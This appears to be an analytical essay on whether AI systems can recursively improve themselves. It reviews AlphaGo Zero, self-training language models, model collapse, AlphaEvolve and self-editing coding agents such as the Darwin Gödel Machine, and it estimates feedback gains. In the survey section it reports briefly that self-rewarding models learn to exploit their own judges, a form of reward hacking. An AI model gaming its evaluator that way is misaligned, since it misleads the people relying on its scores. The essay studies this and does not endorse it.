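After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under match conditions. DeepMind then trained a second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. The table uses ratings from a separate tournament. GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

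| Program | Learned from human games | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero used this small number of chips to play, not to train. If training games averaged 200 moves, playing all 4.9 million one after another at 0.4 seconds a move would take more than twelve years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have had to run about 1,500 games at once.

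### Why the steep rise was not recursive

In AlphaGo Zero's feedback loop, a better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to imitate. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the program to introduce Good's intelligence explosion, but Good imagined a machine that designs its successor, which AlphaGo Zero did not do. Like the draughts program that only adjusts its point values, it became better at playing but not at learning. Its learning algorithm, the size and layout of its network, the formula that guided its search and the rules of Go all stayed the same throughout training.

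Improvement in such a loop depends on a gap between the search and the network. Once the network can predict what the search will choose, training no longer improves it. The gap was still large in the finished program, since the network without search had a rating of only 3,055. The search was finding good moves that the network could not predict, probably in part because a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount.

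AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed. The first version went from random play to above 3,739 Elo points in a day and a half, while a larger version took 40 days to reach 5,185. These were separate runs with different networks, so the comparison is rough.

The researchers also tested how much the fixed parts mattered by training networks of different designs on the same set of games. Replacing the older type of network with a residual network, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points. Using a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner, instead of two, added about another 600. People had to make both changes because AlphaGo Zero could not alter its own network design.

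### Giving the program more to change

The smallest addition is to let the program tune its own settings, and DeepMind did part of this. One setting controls how much the search explores moves it has rarely tried. The researchers chose the search settings with a statistical method that predicts from earlier trials which values will work best, and they judged the values by how well the program played against itself. Before the 40-day run, they tuned the settings again using the network from the three-day run, so an earlier version of the program helped configure a later one. But as with Watson's weights, the gains end once the tuning method finds the best combination, and a stronger Go player would not make that method better.

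A much larger addition is to let a machine discover the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the network. People wrote this rule, the fourth step of the loop, for AlphaGo Zero. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to automate such work for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The system discovered a rule using only toy problems, and the rule also worked fairly well on Atari video games.

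Oh et al. (2025, *Nature*) did this on a much larger scale. Their learning rule was a second neural network, the meta-network, which took in an agent's predictions and rewards and determined how the agent should change. The meta-network started out random, so at first the agents learned nothing useful. The researchers ran a large population of agents in different games, all with the same meta-network, and estimated how well each one performed after learning. They then calculated which small change to the meta-network would have made the agents perform better, made that change, and repeated the process.

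The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. The researchers then used it unchanged to train new agents on two collections of games that had not been used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, came from a larger set that included those collections. The researchers also tested both rules on three games that were new to both. On several benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed rules. The discovery process produced stronger rules when it used more games and more varied ones.

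The learning rule can now change, but the level above it is still fixed. People designed the meta-network and the method for improving it, and they chose the games. Discovering the rule also took a lot of play, which *GREMLIN* (2026) estimates at about 600 million steps per Atari game for Disco57, or about 34 billion in total. *GREMLIN* also lets the system generate its own training environments, which automates another of the researchers' jobs. It used only about 225 million steps, in much simpler environments, and did not establish that this was enough training.

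The agents that learned from Disco57 played games but did not work on the discovery procedure, so a better learning rule made them better players without improving the search for the next rule. For recursion, the agents would have to help with that search. One could measure the feedback gain by counting the steps each discovery took. If the first rule took 34 billion steps and the next two improvements of the same size took 17 billion and 8 billion, the search would be speeding up. If each took longer than the last, the search would be getting harder faster than the agents got better at it. This experiment is still hypothetical, and so is an agent that can both play video games well and do research on learning algorithms.

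The third addition is to let the program move to other games. DeepMind replaced the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go with more general ones, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the result, AlphaZero. It learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and beat a champion program at each. However, it learned each game separately, with a new network that started from random values, so learning Go gave it no head start in chess.

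Disco57 comes closer to a system that learns new games faster because of the games it has already seen, since its learning rule also worked on unfamiliar games. This may have limits too, because the researchers discovered these rules with agents that learned alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) calls it an open question what happens when an agent has a teammate that is also learning.

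The evaluator becomes a bigger obstacle outside games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding or the search for new materials. The rules of Go determine the winner instantly and without error, but a new material may have to be made and tested in a laboratory. Such tests lengthen the generation time, however quickly the program learns.

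### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he recalled that Hanson had doubted the importance of an AI's overall design and expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, came from one laboratory, and used none of the knowledge about Go that humans had built up over centuries, yet it played better than its predecessors. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than all of them. "You don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM," he wrote. He admitted that he would not have predicted progress this fast.

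The two 600-point gains support his view about design, at least in Go. His comparison between three days of training and centuries of human learning is less fair, because the three days came after decades of research on search and neural networks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that computers took about 49 years to get from a human beginner's level to beyond the best players. DeepMind's lead did not last long. By August 2018, the volunteers behind Leela had a strong chess engine that used the method DeepMind had published.

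Hanson replied that he didn't dispute fast progress at particular tasks, but doubted that one small system would take over. Computer science already had simple, general tools that far surpass people, such as methods for sorting lists, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. He still expected broad intelligence to need a complicated combination of many such tools. Progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and he estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

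A reader reasonably objected that Hanson treated the result as almost no evidence, although one learned network had replaced many parts that programmers used to build by hand. But Hanson was right that the result provided little evidence about a takeover by one project. It also provides little evidence about recursion, as Yudkowsky's own remark about FOOM shows, because AlphaGo Zero improved this steeply with a fixed learning algorithm.

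Another reader said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept becoming more capable for a long time without becoming more complex. Some evidence of this appeared within a few years. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, rereading Yudkowsky's post, commented that one could say much the same about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design and a lot of computing power beat many specialised algorithms. But those models learned from text that people had written, so they depended on the kind of accumulated human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

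## Language models that improve their own training

Developers train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the same model can then write code, translate a letter or explain a proof, so it is not a narrow system. But when researchers have such a model improve itself, the loop is usually narrow because the model changes one input to its training, such as the data or the code, and people supply the rest.

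A model can write far faster than people can, so it could in principle produce its own training data. Training it on everything it wrote would only teach it to carry on as before, so most methods add a filter. The model generates many answers, an evaluator rejects the bad ones, and developers train the model on the rest. For example, if a model solves a problem in 40 of 100 attempts and developers train it on only those 40 correct answers, it will probably succeed more often in the next round.

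### From an answer key to self-written lessons

The simplest way to filter the training data a model generates is to check its answers against an answer key. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J, a fairly small language model, questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then retrained the original model on all the reasoning they had kept and had the retrained model try the questions again.

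The first round raised the model's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from under 1 percent to 32 percent. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 percent of its addition problems right, including some with longer numbers. On a test of common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 37 percent to 72.5 percent before levelling off.

This loop has some feedback, because a model that solves more questions supplies more examples for the next round. But the questions and the answer key stay fixed, so new examples run out once the model can solve most of them. The filter also lets bad reasoning into the training data when the model guesses correctly, which happens one time in five on a question with five choices.

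The next addition is to let the model judge its own answers. Yuan and colleagues did this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first trained Meta's Llama 2 on a few thousand examples from people, some of which showed how to grade an answer. The model then wrote several answers to each request and scored each one out of five. The researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring answers and away from the lowest-scoring ones.

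| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from people only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The judge's agreement with human rankings matters most for recursion, because the same judge filters the data for the next round. Agreement rose by 1.7 points and then by 1.3, which would suggest a feedback gain of about 0.8, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend. The win rate probably overstates the model's improvement. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, and the model's answers more than doubled in length.

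A model that judges itself still needs problems to work on, and in *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own. For example, it might write a short program that reverses a list and drops every second item, and choose the input 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A computer runs the program and gets 5, 3, 1. The model then has to predict that output without running the program. In other tasks, it has to find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples.

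The model earned a reward for setting problems as well as for solving them. It earned nothing for setting a problem it always or never solved, and otherwise earned more for setting a harder one. It would earn 0.75 for setting a problem it solved in two of eight attempts, but only 0.125 for one it solved in seven. This kept the problems near the limit of the model's ability as that ability grew.

A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) improved its average score on separate coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 points, to 50.4 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and levelled off after about 200 training steps, while a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2 points. Runaway self-improvement would require stronger systems to gain more, as they did here. But people chose the models' sizes, and training could not increase them. The types of problem,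 the reward formula and the learning algorithm also stayed fixed.

SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), comes closer to recursion because the model learns to write better training data. In one experiment, the model read a passage, wrote notes on it, trained on the notes, and then answered questions without seeing the passage again. The researchers rewarded it for writing the kind of notes that led to better answers.

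Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 percent correct answers. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7 percent, and two rounds of training the model to write notes raised it to 47 percent. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 percent. The model had therefore improved its note-writing, the step that produced its improvements, as the imaginary Watson did when its editor rewrote itself.

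Later rounds added little, though. The model had already found a good style, which was to break the passage into short separate facts, so there was little more to gain from restyling. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones, and a loop like this cannot run for long if each improvement damages the previous ones.

### What happens without an outside check

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the reliability of the evaluator was the bottleneck throughout. Self-training worked well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and less well elsewhere. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's unaided opinion of itself, and find that self-improvement is stronger with more reliable evaluators. In their account, models that reward themselves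 learn to exploit their own judges, much as heuristic H59 exploited EURISKO's scoring system.

One of the papers in the survey tested nine language models on revising translations of literature. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and helped less with errors of meaning. The models moved the text towards how they would have written it, which may look like improvement to a judge with the same habits. Chen and colleagues add that almost all new systems use an outside signal, such as the result of running a program, which they call "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

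A model that trains on its own output may get worse if nothing corrects it, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. The ninth generation, given an opening about medieval church architecture, produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

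When each language model learns from text written by the previous one, sampling alone can make rare facts and phrases disappear, while common ones become more common. Suppose one sentence in a hundred mentions badgers, and each model learns from 100 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those sentences mentions them, in which case no later model will learn about badgers.

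Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate how fast diversity falls in a simple model. They measure diversity by the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies it finds in N samples, it loses an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples, 63 percent of the diversity is lost after 100 generations. With a million samples, the same loss takes a million generations, so this process would be very slow in a large training run. Real training can cause other errors that build up faster.

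Developers can prevent collapse by keeping some of the original data or adding new data. Zenil and colleagues show that the share of outside data can shrink towards zero, as long as the total correction over time is large enough. If outside data makes up half of the mixture in one generation, a third in the next, then a quarter and so on, only 1 percent of the initial error is left after 99 generations. But if the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error remains forever.

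### Zenil's result and the evidence for a ceiling

The paper by Zenil and colleagues argues that language models cannot bring about a runaway by training on their own output alone. Let Q be the probabilities that the present model gives to different texts, and R those of its successor. If the successor learns by predicting text from the present model, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

When a successor is trained to predict text written by the present model, its expected loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the unpredictability of the present model's text, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far the successor differs from the present model, and it is never below zero. The successor therefore minimizes its loss by copying its predecessor exactly, which makes the second term zero. Such training doesn't favor a successor that is better than its predecessor, and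 if sampling errors make the two differ, nothing in the training makes the difference an improvement.

The proof is simple and correct, but it relies on three strict assumptions: the successor is trained only to imitate, the present model supplies all the data, and nothing selects the better outputs. STaR violates the last assumption by rejecting wrong answers, and Absolute Zero does so by running programs to check answers. A self-rewarding model also violates it, but because the model scores its own outputs, it may only be becoming more consistent with itself.

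Zenil and colleagues accept most of this. They describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem" and reject the stronger claim that every generation needs some minimum share of outside data. In their view, a self-improving system needs to build explicit programs, equations or other models of how things work and test them against something independent. They add that leading developers have begun to build systems that do some of this, such as Fable and Astra, and that these systems are no longer purely statistical models. So we can conclude little from the result about whether the best current systems could improve themselves.

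Their experiments give more direct evidence of a weakness in language models. They gave 26 models digit sequences generated by short programs, and compared the models' predictions with those of a simple method that uses only how often each digit has appeared. An ideal predictor that gave this counting method a 10 percent weight among its hypotheses could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. Being one bit behind means giving half as much probability to what actually happened. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

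The results did not show that larger models came closer to the ideal. This is a reason to doubt that more computing power alone will give a language model a general ability to discover how things work. But the experiment tested prediction without tools, and a model that predicts digits badly may still write a useful program that a computer can check.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims more broadly that "current self-improvement consistently saturates". It notes that models usually stop improving a piece of text after a few revisions and often fail to correct their own errors. It also treats model collapse as a separate limit that would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself. This last claim is too strong unless the system keeps replacing its data with its own output, since a developer can keep the old data.

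The best evidence against a low ceiling comes from loops with reliable outside evaluators. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on a program that uses language models to rewrite code, reports new records on classic mathematical problems and help in solving some of Paul Erdős's open problems. Those results could not have been in the training data, so a system built on language models can go beyond what people have written. But the language models did not change during the search. The 2026 evidence therefore supports a ceiling for loops without an outside check, but does not establish how far loops with a good outside check can improve.

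### How AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve can also change the second input to training, the code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how the program works:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and shows it to a language model, along with other good versions and their scores.
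3. The language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, often with a quick test first so that broken versions fail early.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and promising versions become the starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve is a real system close to the editor in the Watson thought experiment. It used two versions of Gemini, Google's language model. A smaller, faster version suggested many ideas, and a larger one occasionally suggested better ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years.

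To speed up Gemini's training, AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel, a small routine that the chips run repeatedly, which multiplies large tables of numbers by splitting them into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and on the chip, so engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule by timing its proposals on real chips. It could change how the kernel divided the work but not the calculation itself, so a faster version could not give wrong answers.

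Novikov and colleagues collected a set of table shapes, had AlphaEvolve search using half of them, and tested the resulting rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The kernel had therefore taken only about 5 percent of the training time, so even eliminating it could not have saved more than that.

The search took days, compared with several months for engineers, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing power, and simplified a circuit in a future Google chip. A later step in the design process caught the same simplification independently, so that change probably made no difference to the finished chip.

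### What ten savings of 1 percent add up to

Suppose AlphaEvolve cut the training time by another 1 percent in each of ten generations of Gemini. Training would then take 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, of the original time. That is 9.6 percent less time, or a speed-up of about 10.6 percent. This would be worth a great deal of money to Google, but it would not be runaway self-improvement.

A runaway would require each saving in training time to make the next one larger. If the first saving were 1 percent and each later one were 1.2 times the previous one, the tenth would be about 5.2 percent, and the ten together would cut training time by 23 percent.

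A rough calculation suggests that each saving in training time does little to increase the next. If training takes 1 percent less time, Google can run about 1 percent more training experiments in a year. Suppose this makes the next saving 1 percent larger, raising it from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. The feedback gain, which is the extra saving divided by the original one, is then 0.01. Steady savings of 1 percent a generation would therefore come almost entirely from engineers giving AlphaEvolve new parts of the code to work on.

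AlphaEvolve could create a stronger feedback loop by improving the quality of the language model it uses. It benefits from larger language models, unlike FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind program of the same kind. When researchers restricted AlphaEvolve to a small model, it did worse at finding ways to multiply matrices. A better Gemini would therefore make AlphaEvolve better, but faster training does not by itself make Gemini better at proposing code. It produces the same model sooner, unless Google spends the saved time on more training.

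Novikov and colleagues suggest closing this gap by training future versions of Gemini on what AlphaEvolve discovers. They expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. They describe the gains so far as "moderate" and say the feedback takes months. The 2026 update reports that Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in chip design and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models. It has no new figure for Gemini's training time.

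People also have to write the evaluators, which can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A faster search doesn't shorten that work much. AlphaEvolve can improve the instructions it gives its language models, which made its search more effective, but the user still has to decide what counts as better.

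### Karpathy's two-day experiment

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run programs, work on the code for training a small language model. He had already tuned the code by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy called the system "autoresearch".

The agent kept a change if it improved the small model's predictions on text outside its training data. With 700 attempts, a few changes might pass this test by luck, like the useless changes in the Watson example. Karpathy therefore tried the 20 changes on a model with twice as many layers. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is good evidence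 that the improvements were not just luck.

The saving was much larger than Gemini's 1 percent, partly because a small project has more left to improve than code that Google's engineers have worked on for years. But the feedback gain was zero, because none of the 20 changes altered the agent, which was far more capable than the small model it was improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists Karpathy's work among "minor examples" of AI partly automating AI research, which seems right.

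To add recursion, Karpathy would have had to use the improved code to train the next agent. The 20 changes might not have helped with a model thousands of times larger, and testing them would have required a training run that takes months instead of two hours. Experiments on small models have a short generation time because those models are too small to do the research themselves.

### From 3 times to 52 times

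In a similar task, Anthropic gives each of its new Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

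These are the company's own figures, but even if they are somewhat too high, the improvement in less than a year is very large. It weakens the argument that language models can only make small adjustments to training code. However, the rise from 3 to 52 can't be used to estimate a feedback gain.

Each Claude model began with the same slow code, so Mythos Preview did not build on the speed-up that Opus 4 had found. Anthropic also did not use the faster code to train Mythos Preview. It made the better model with more research, data and computing power, and the task measured the result. AI did some of that research, but the two scores don't measure its contribution. A chess engine's rating could rise just as steeply from year to year even if no version helped to build the next.

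The size of the speed-up also depends on the starting code. A good programmer can make a program that wastes most of its time many times faster, but the next programmer will find much less to remove. Companies have already spent years optimizing the code for their largest models, so a model that achieves a 52-fold speed-up on the test may save only a few percent on its own training.

Even if Anthropic could make every training run 52 times as fast, its research as a whole would not speed up by that much. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results. Making the runs 3 times as fast would speed up the research 1.5 times, and making them 52 times as fast would speed it up 1.96 times. The stronger model's score on the task is about seventeen times the weaker model's, but the research would be only about 30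 percent faster.

In Burtsev's terms, the task provides some evidence about the recursive gain a, but none about how much of that gain reaches the next model (χ) or how quickly the remaining problems get harder (σ).

A direct test would have to use real training code and compare two models on the same remaining problems. Suppose a model cuts the cost of training by 10 percent, and the company spends the saving on making its successor better, with nothing else changed. Both models then look for further savings in the improved code, using the same amount of computing power. If the old model finds 4 percent and the successor finds 5, the original 10 percent saving produced one more percentage point, a feedback gain of 0.1. For a gain of 1, the successor would have to find 14 percent when the old model found 4.

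## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Running that test on a large language model could take months per cycle, because someone has to train each successor. A coding agent can complete a cycle in hours, because it can rewrite its scaffolding without changing the model. An agent is a language model plus this scaffolding, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and sequence of steps. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

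Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a calendar program that puts a 29 February in every year. The scaffolding sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model requests a file, and the scaffolding opens it and returns the text. The model writes a correction, the scaffolding saves it and runs some tests, and this continues until the tests pass or the agent runs out of attempts. The scaffolding is itself a program, often written in Python, which the model can write. The agent can therefore work on its own scaffolding as it would on the calendar program, which makes it the closest real match to the imaginary Watson whose editor rewrote itself.

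### An improver that improves itself

In an early test, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a very short piece of scaffolding called an "improver". It takes any program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code, and repeated this with each new version.

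An improver was scored by how good solutions to a puzzle became after it worked on them. The puzzle uses strings of ten binary digits. Each string is labeled by whether the digits in the same few hidden positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some labels are wrong. A solution has to predict the labels of new strings.

The average score rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3 percent. Yet the original improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65 percent) than with GPT-4 (61 percent), whose more complicated solutions often ran out of time. The starting score was therefore a poor predictor of which model could improve its own scaffolding.

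GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies replaced pieces of text at random in a few lines of code. A short puzzle solution could still work after this, but the improver was longer and was usually damaged more. GPT-4's better improvers kept several good solutions at once and varied how exploratory the next attempts were. One of them also helped with problems that had not been used to develop it. It raised the score from 21 to 75 percent on a standard logic problem, but by less than two points on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

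These results place a threshold somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at least for this puzzle and this starting improver. A program that edits itself gets worse below this threshold and better above it. This differs from the threshold at k = 1, because every round can help while the gains shrink toward zero, as in Chalmers's fading series. Zelikman and colleagues measured whether the improvements were above zero, but a runaway depends on whether each one is at least as large as the last.

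They also warn that an improver that is better at puzzles is not necessarily better at improving itself. They do not claim full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

### Proving a change or testing it

A program that edits itself could avoid getting worse by making only changes it has proved useful. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program that does this. Part of the program searches for a mathematical proof that a change to its code would increase its expected total reward. When the search finds a proof, the program makes the change, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof search.

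Schmidhuber proved that such rewrites are optimal, within the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel found on what can be proved. But the guarantee covers only the changes the machine makes, not how often it will find a proof or whether the next useful change will be larger or smaller. A Gödel machine might therefore make one small, safe improvement and then search for centuries without finding another.

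In practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI agent will help. A new tool for running tests might make an agent better at fixing bugs, or it might confuse the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system makes the change and then tests the new agent on a set of programming tasks. It works as follows:

1. The system chooses an agent from an archive, which at first contains a single simple agent.
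2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The chosen agent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger test.
5. The system stores every new agent that still works, including ones that score worse than their parents.

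The first step favours agents with high scores and agents with few working children. For example, an agent that scores 50 percent and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30 percent and has none gets 0.12. The system is therefore slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent, which might lead to new designs.

### What the self-editing contributed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds with agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The first agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it. Later agents could view selected lines, replace a single piece of text, and choose the best of several attempts at a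 problem.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. With two rounds running at a time, that is roughly eight hours and $275 for each new agent.

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one ability removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14 percent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
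| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row shows improvement without recursion. The first agent kept proposing changes to the others but never got better at it, and its changes still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Letting the improved agents do the editing added the other 11.

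These figures allow a crude estimate of the feedback gain. With a constant gain k, feedback multiplies the total improvement by 1/(1 − k). Here the factor was 30/19, or about 1.6, so k is about 0.37. The Polyglot scores give about 0.42. Either estimate would be too low if the run ended before later improvements could appear. They could also be too high, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor, and even a score from 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points. Still, these results show no sign of a gain near 1.

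The archive mattered more than the self-editing. Without it, an agent that damaged its own editing tools had to repair itself with those same tools, and the score barely rose. About 51 percent of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in both the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive. Self-editing raised that share only when the system could go back to an earlier agent.

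### Did later rounds gain more or less?

When the first agent made all the edits, progress nearly stopped after some early gains. The full system kept finding better agents for longer, but whether more than 80 rounds would have continued to help remains an open question. Yampolskiy would expect returns to diminish once a program has found the easy improvements. There were many of those to find because the researchers had deliberately started with a simple agent. The final agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked. A harder test would be whether the loop could improve the best scaffolding that people have written.

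Even a complete record of the scores would not reliably show how good an agent is at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the measures that earlier systems used to choose agents with how well those agents' descendants later performed, and found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' performance.

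The system judges an agent by the combined test results of the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 20 of 60 each, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its three children pass 33 of 60 each. A scores higher than B on its own, but A and its children together pass 37.5 percent of their tests, while B and its children pass about 51 percent, so the system is more likely to edit B. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later improvement on the two benchmarks. The best agent solved 56.7 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in the experiment, and the search used less than half the computing time of earlier methods.

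Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew an agent's true potential in this sense could imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources and that agents can repeat their tests under the same conditions. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem difficult, and the real system has only an estimate of the potential. The theorem therefore only weakly supports describing the system as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. The experiments are more useful because they show that choosing agents by estimated potential works better than choosing them by score.

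### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its second step, in which o1 followed human-written instructions for coding agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. It combined the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes improvements into one program that could rewrite both.

In coding, the extra freedom did not produce larger gains. The new system went from 14 to 34 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 38. But when the task was to predict which research papers a conference had accepted, the new system's median score rose from 0 to 71 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0 with its coding instructions and reached 59 percent after the researchers rewrote them by hand. The gap between 71 and 59 was not statistically significant, so the new system's only advantage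 may be that it automates this rewriting.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the task. They froze an improver, gave it 50 attempts to build a better agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and recorded how far the best result beat the starting agent. The count proposed for Watson's editor would work similarly.

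The original improver had a median gain of zero, and improvers from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine did hardly any better. Improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot control had a large gain. They had acquired ways to remember earlier attempts and track performance, which also helped with mathematics. This is some of the most direct evidence that a program can get better at making improvements. It probably overstates the effect, though, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the gain could have come from fixing that.

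The experiment compares an improver before and after evolution, so it measures only one step. To estimate a feedback gain, the researchers would need to freeze improvers at several stages and give each the same 50 attempts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### The parts that stayed fixed

The most important fixed part is the language model, because it limits how much the agent can improve by editing its scaffolding. Replacing the model can raise this limit. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their best SWE-bench agent, its score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 percent. The same model scored only 19.0 percent in the original scaffolding, so the higher score depended on combining the newer model with the better scaffolding.

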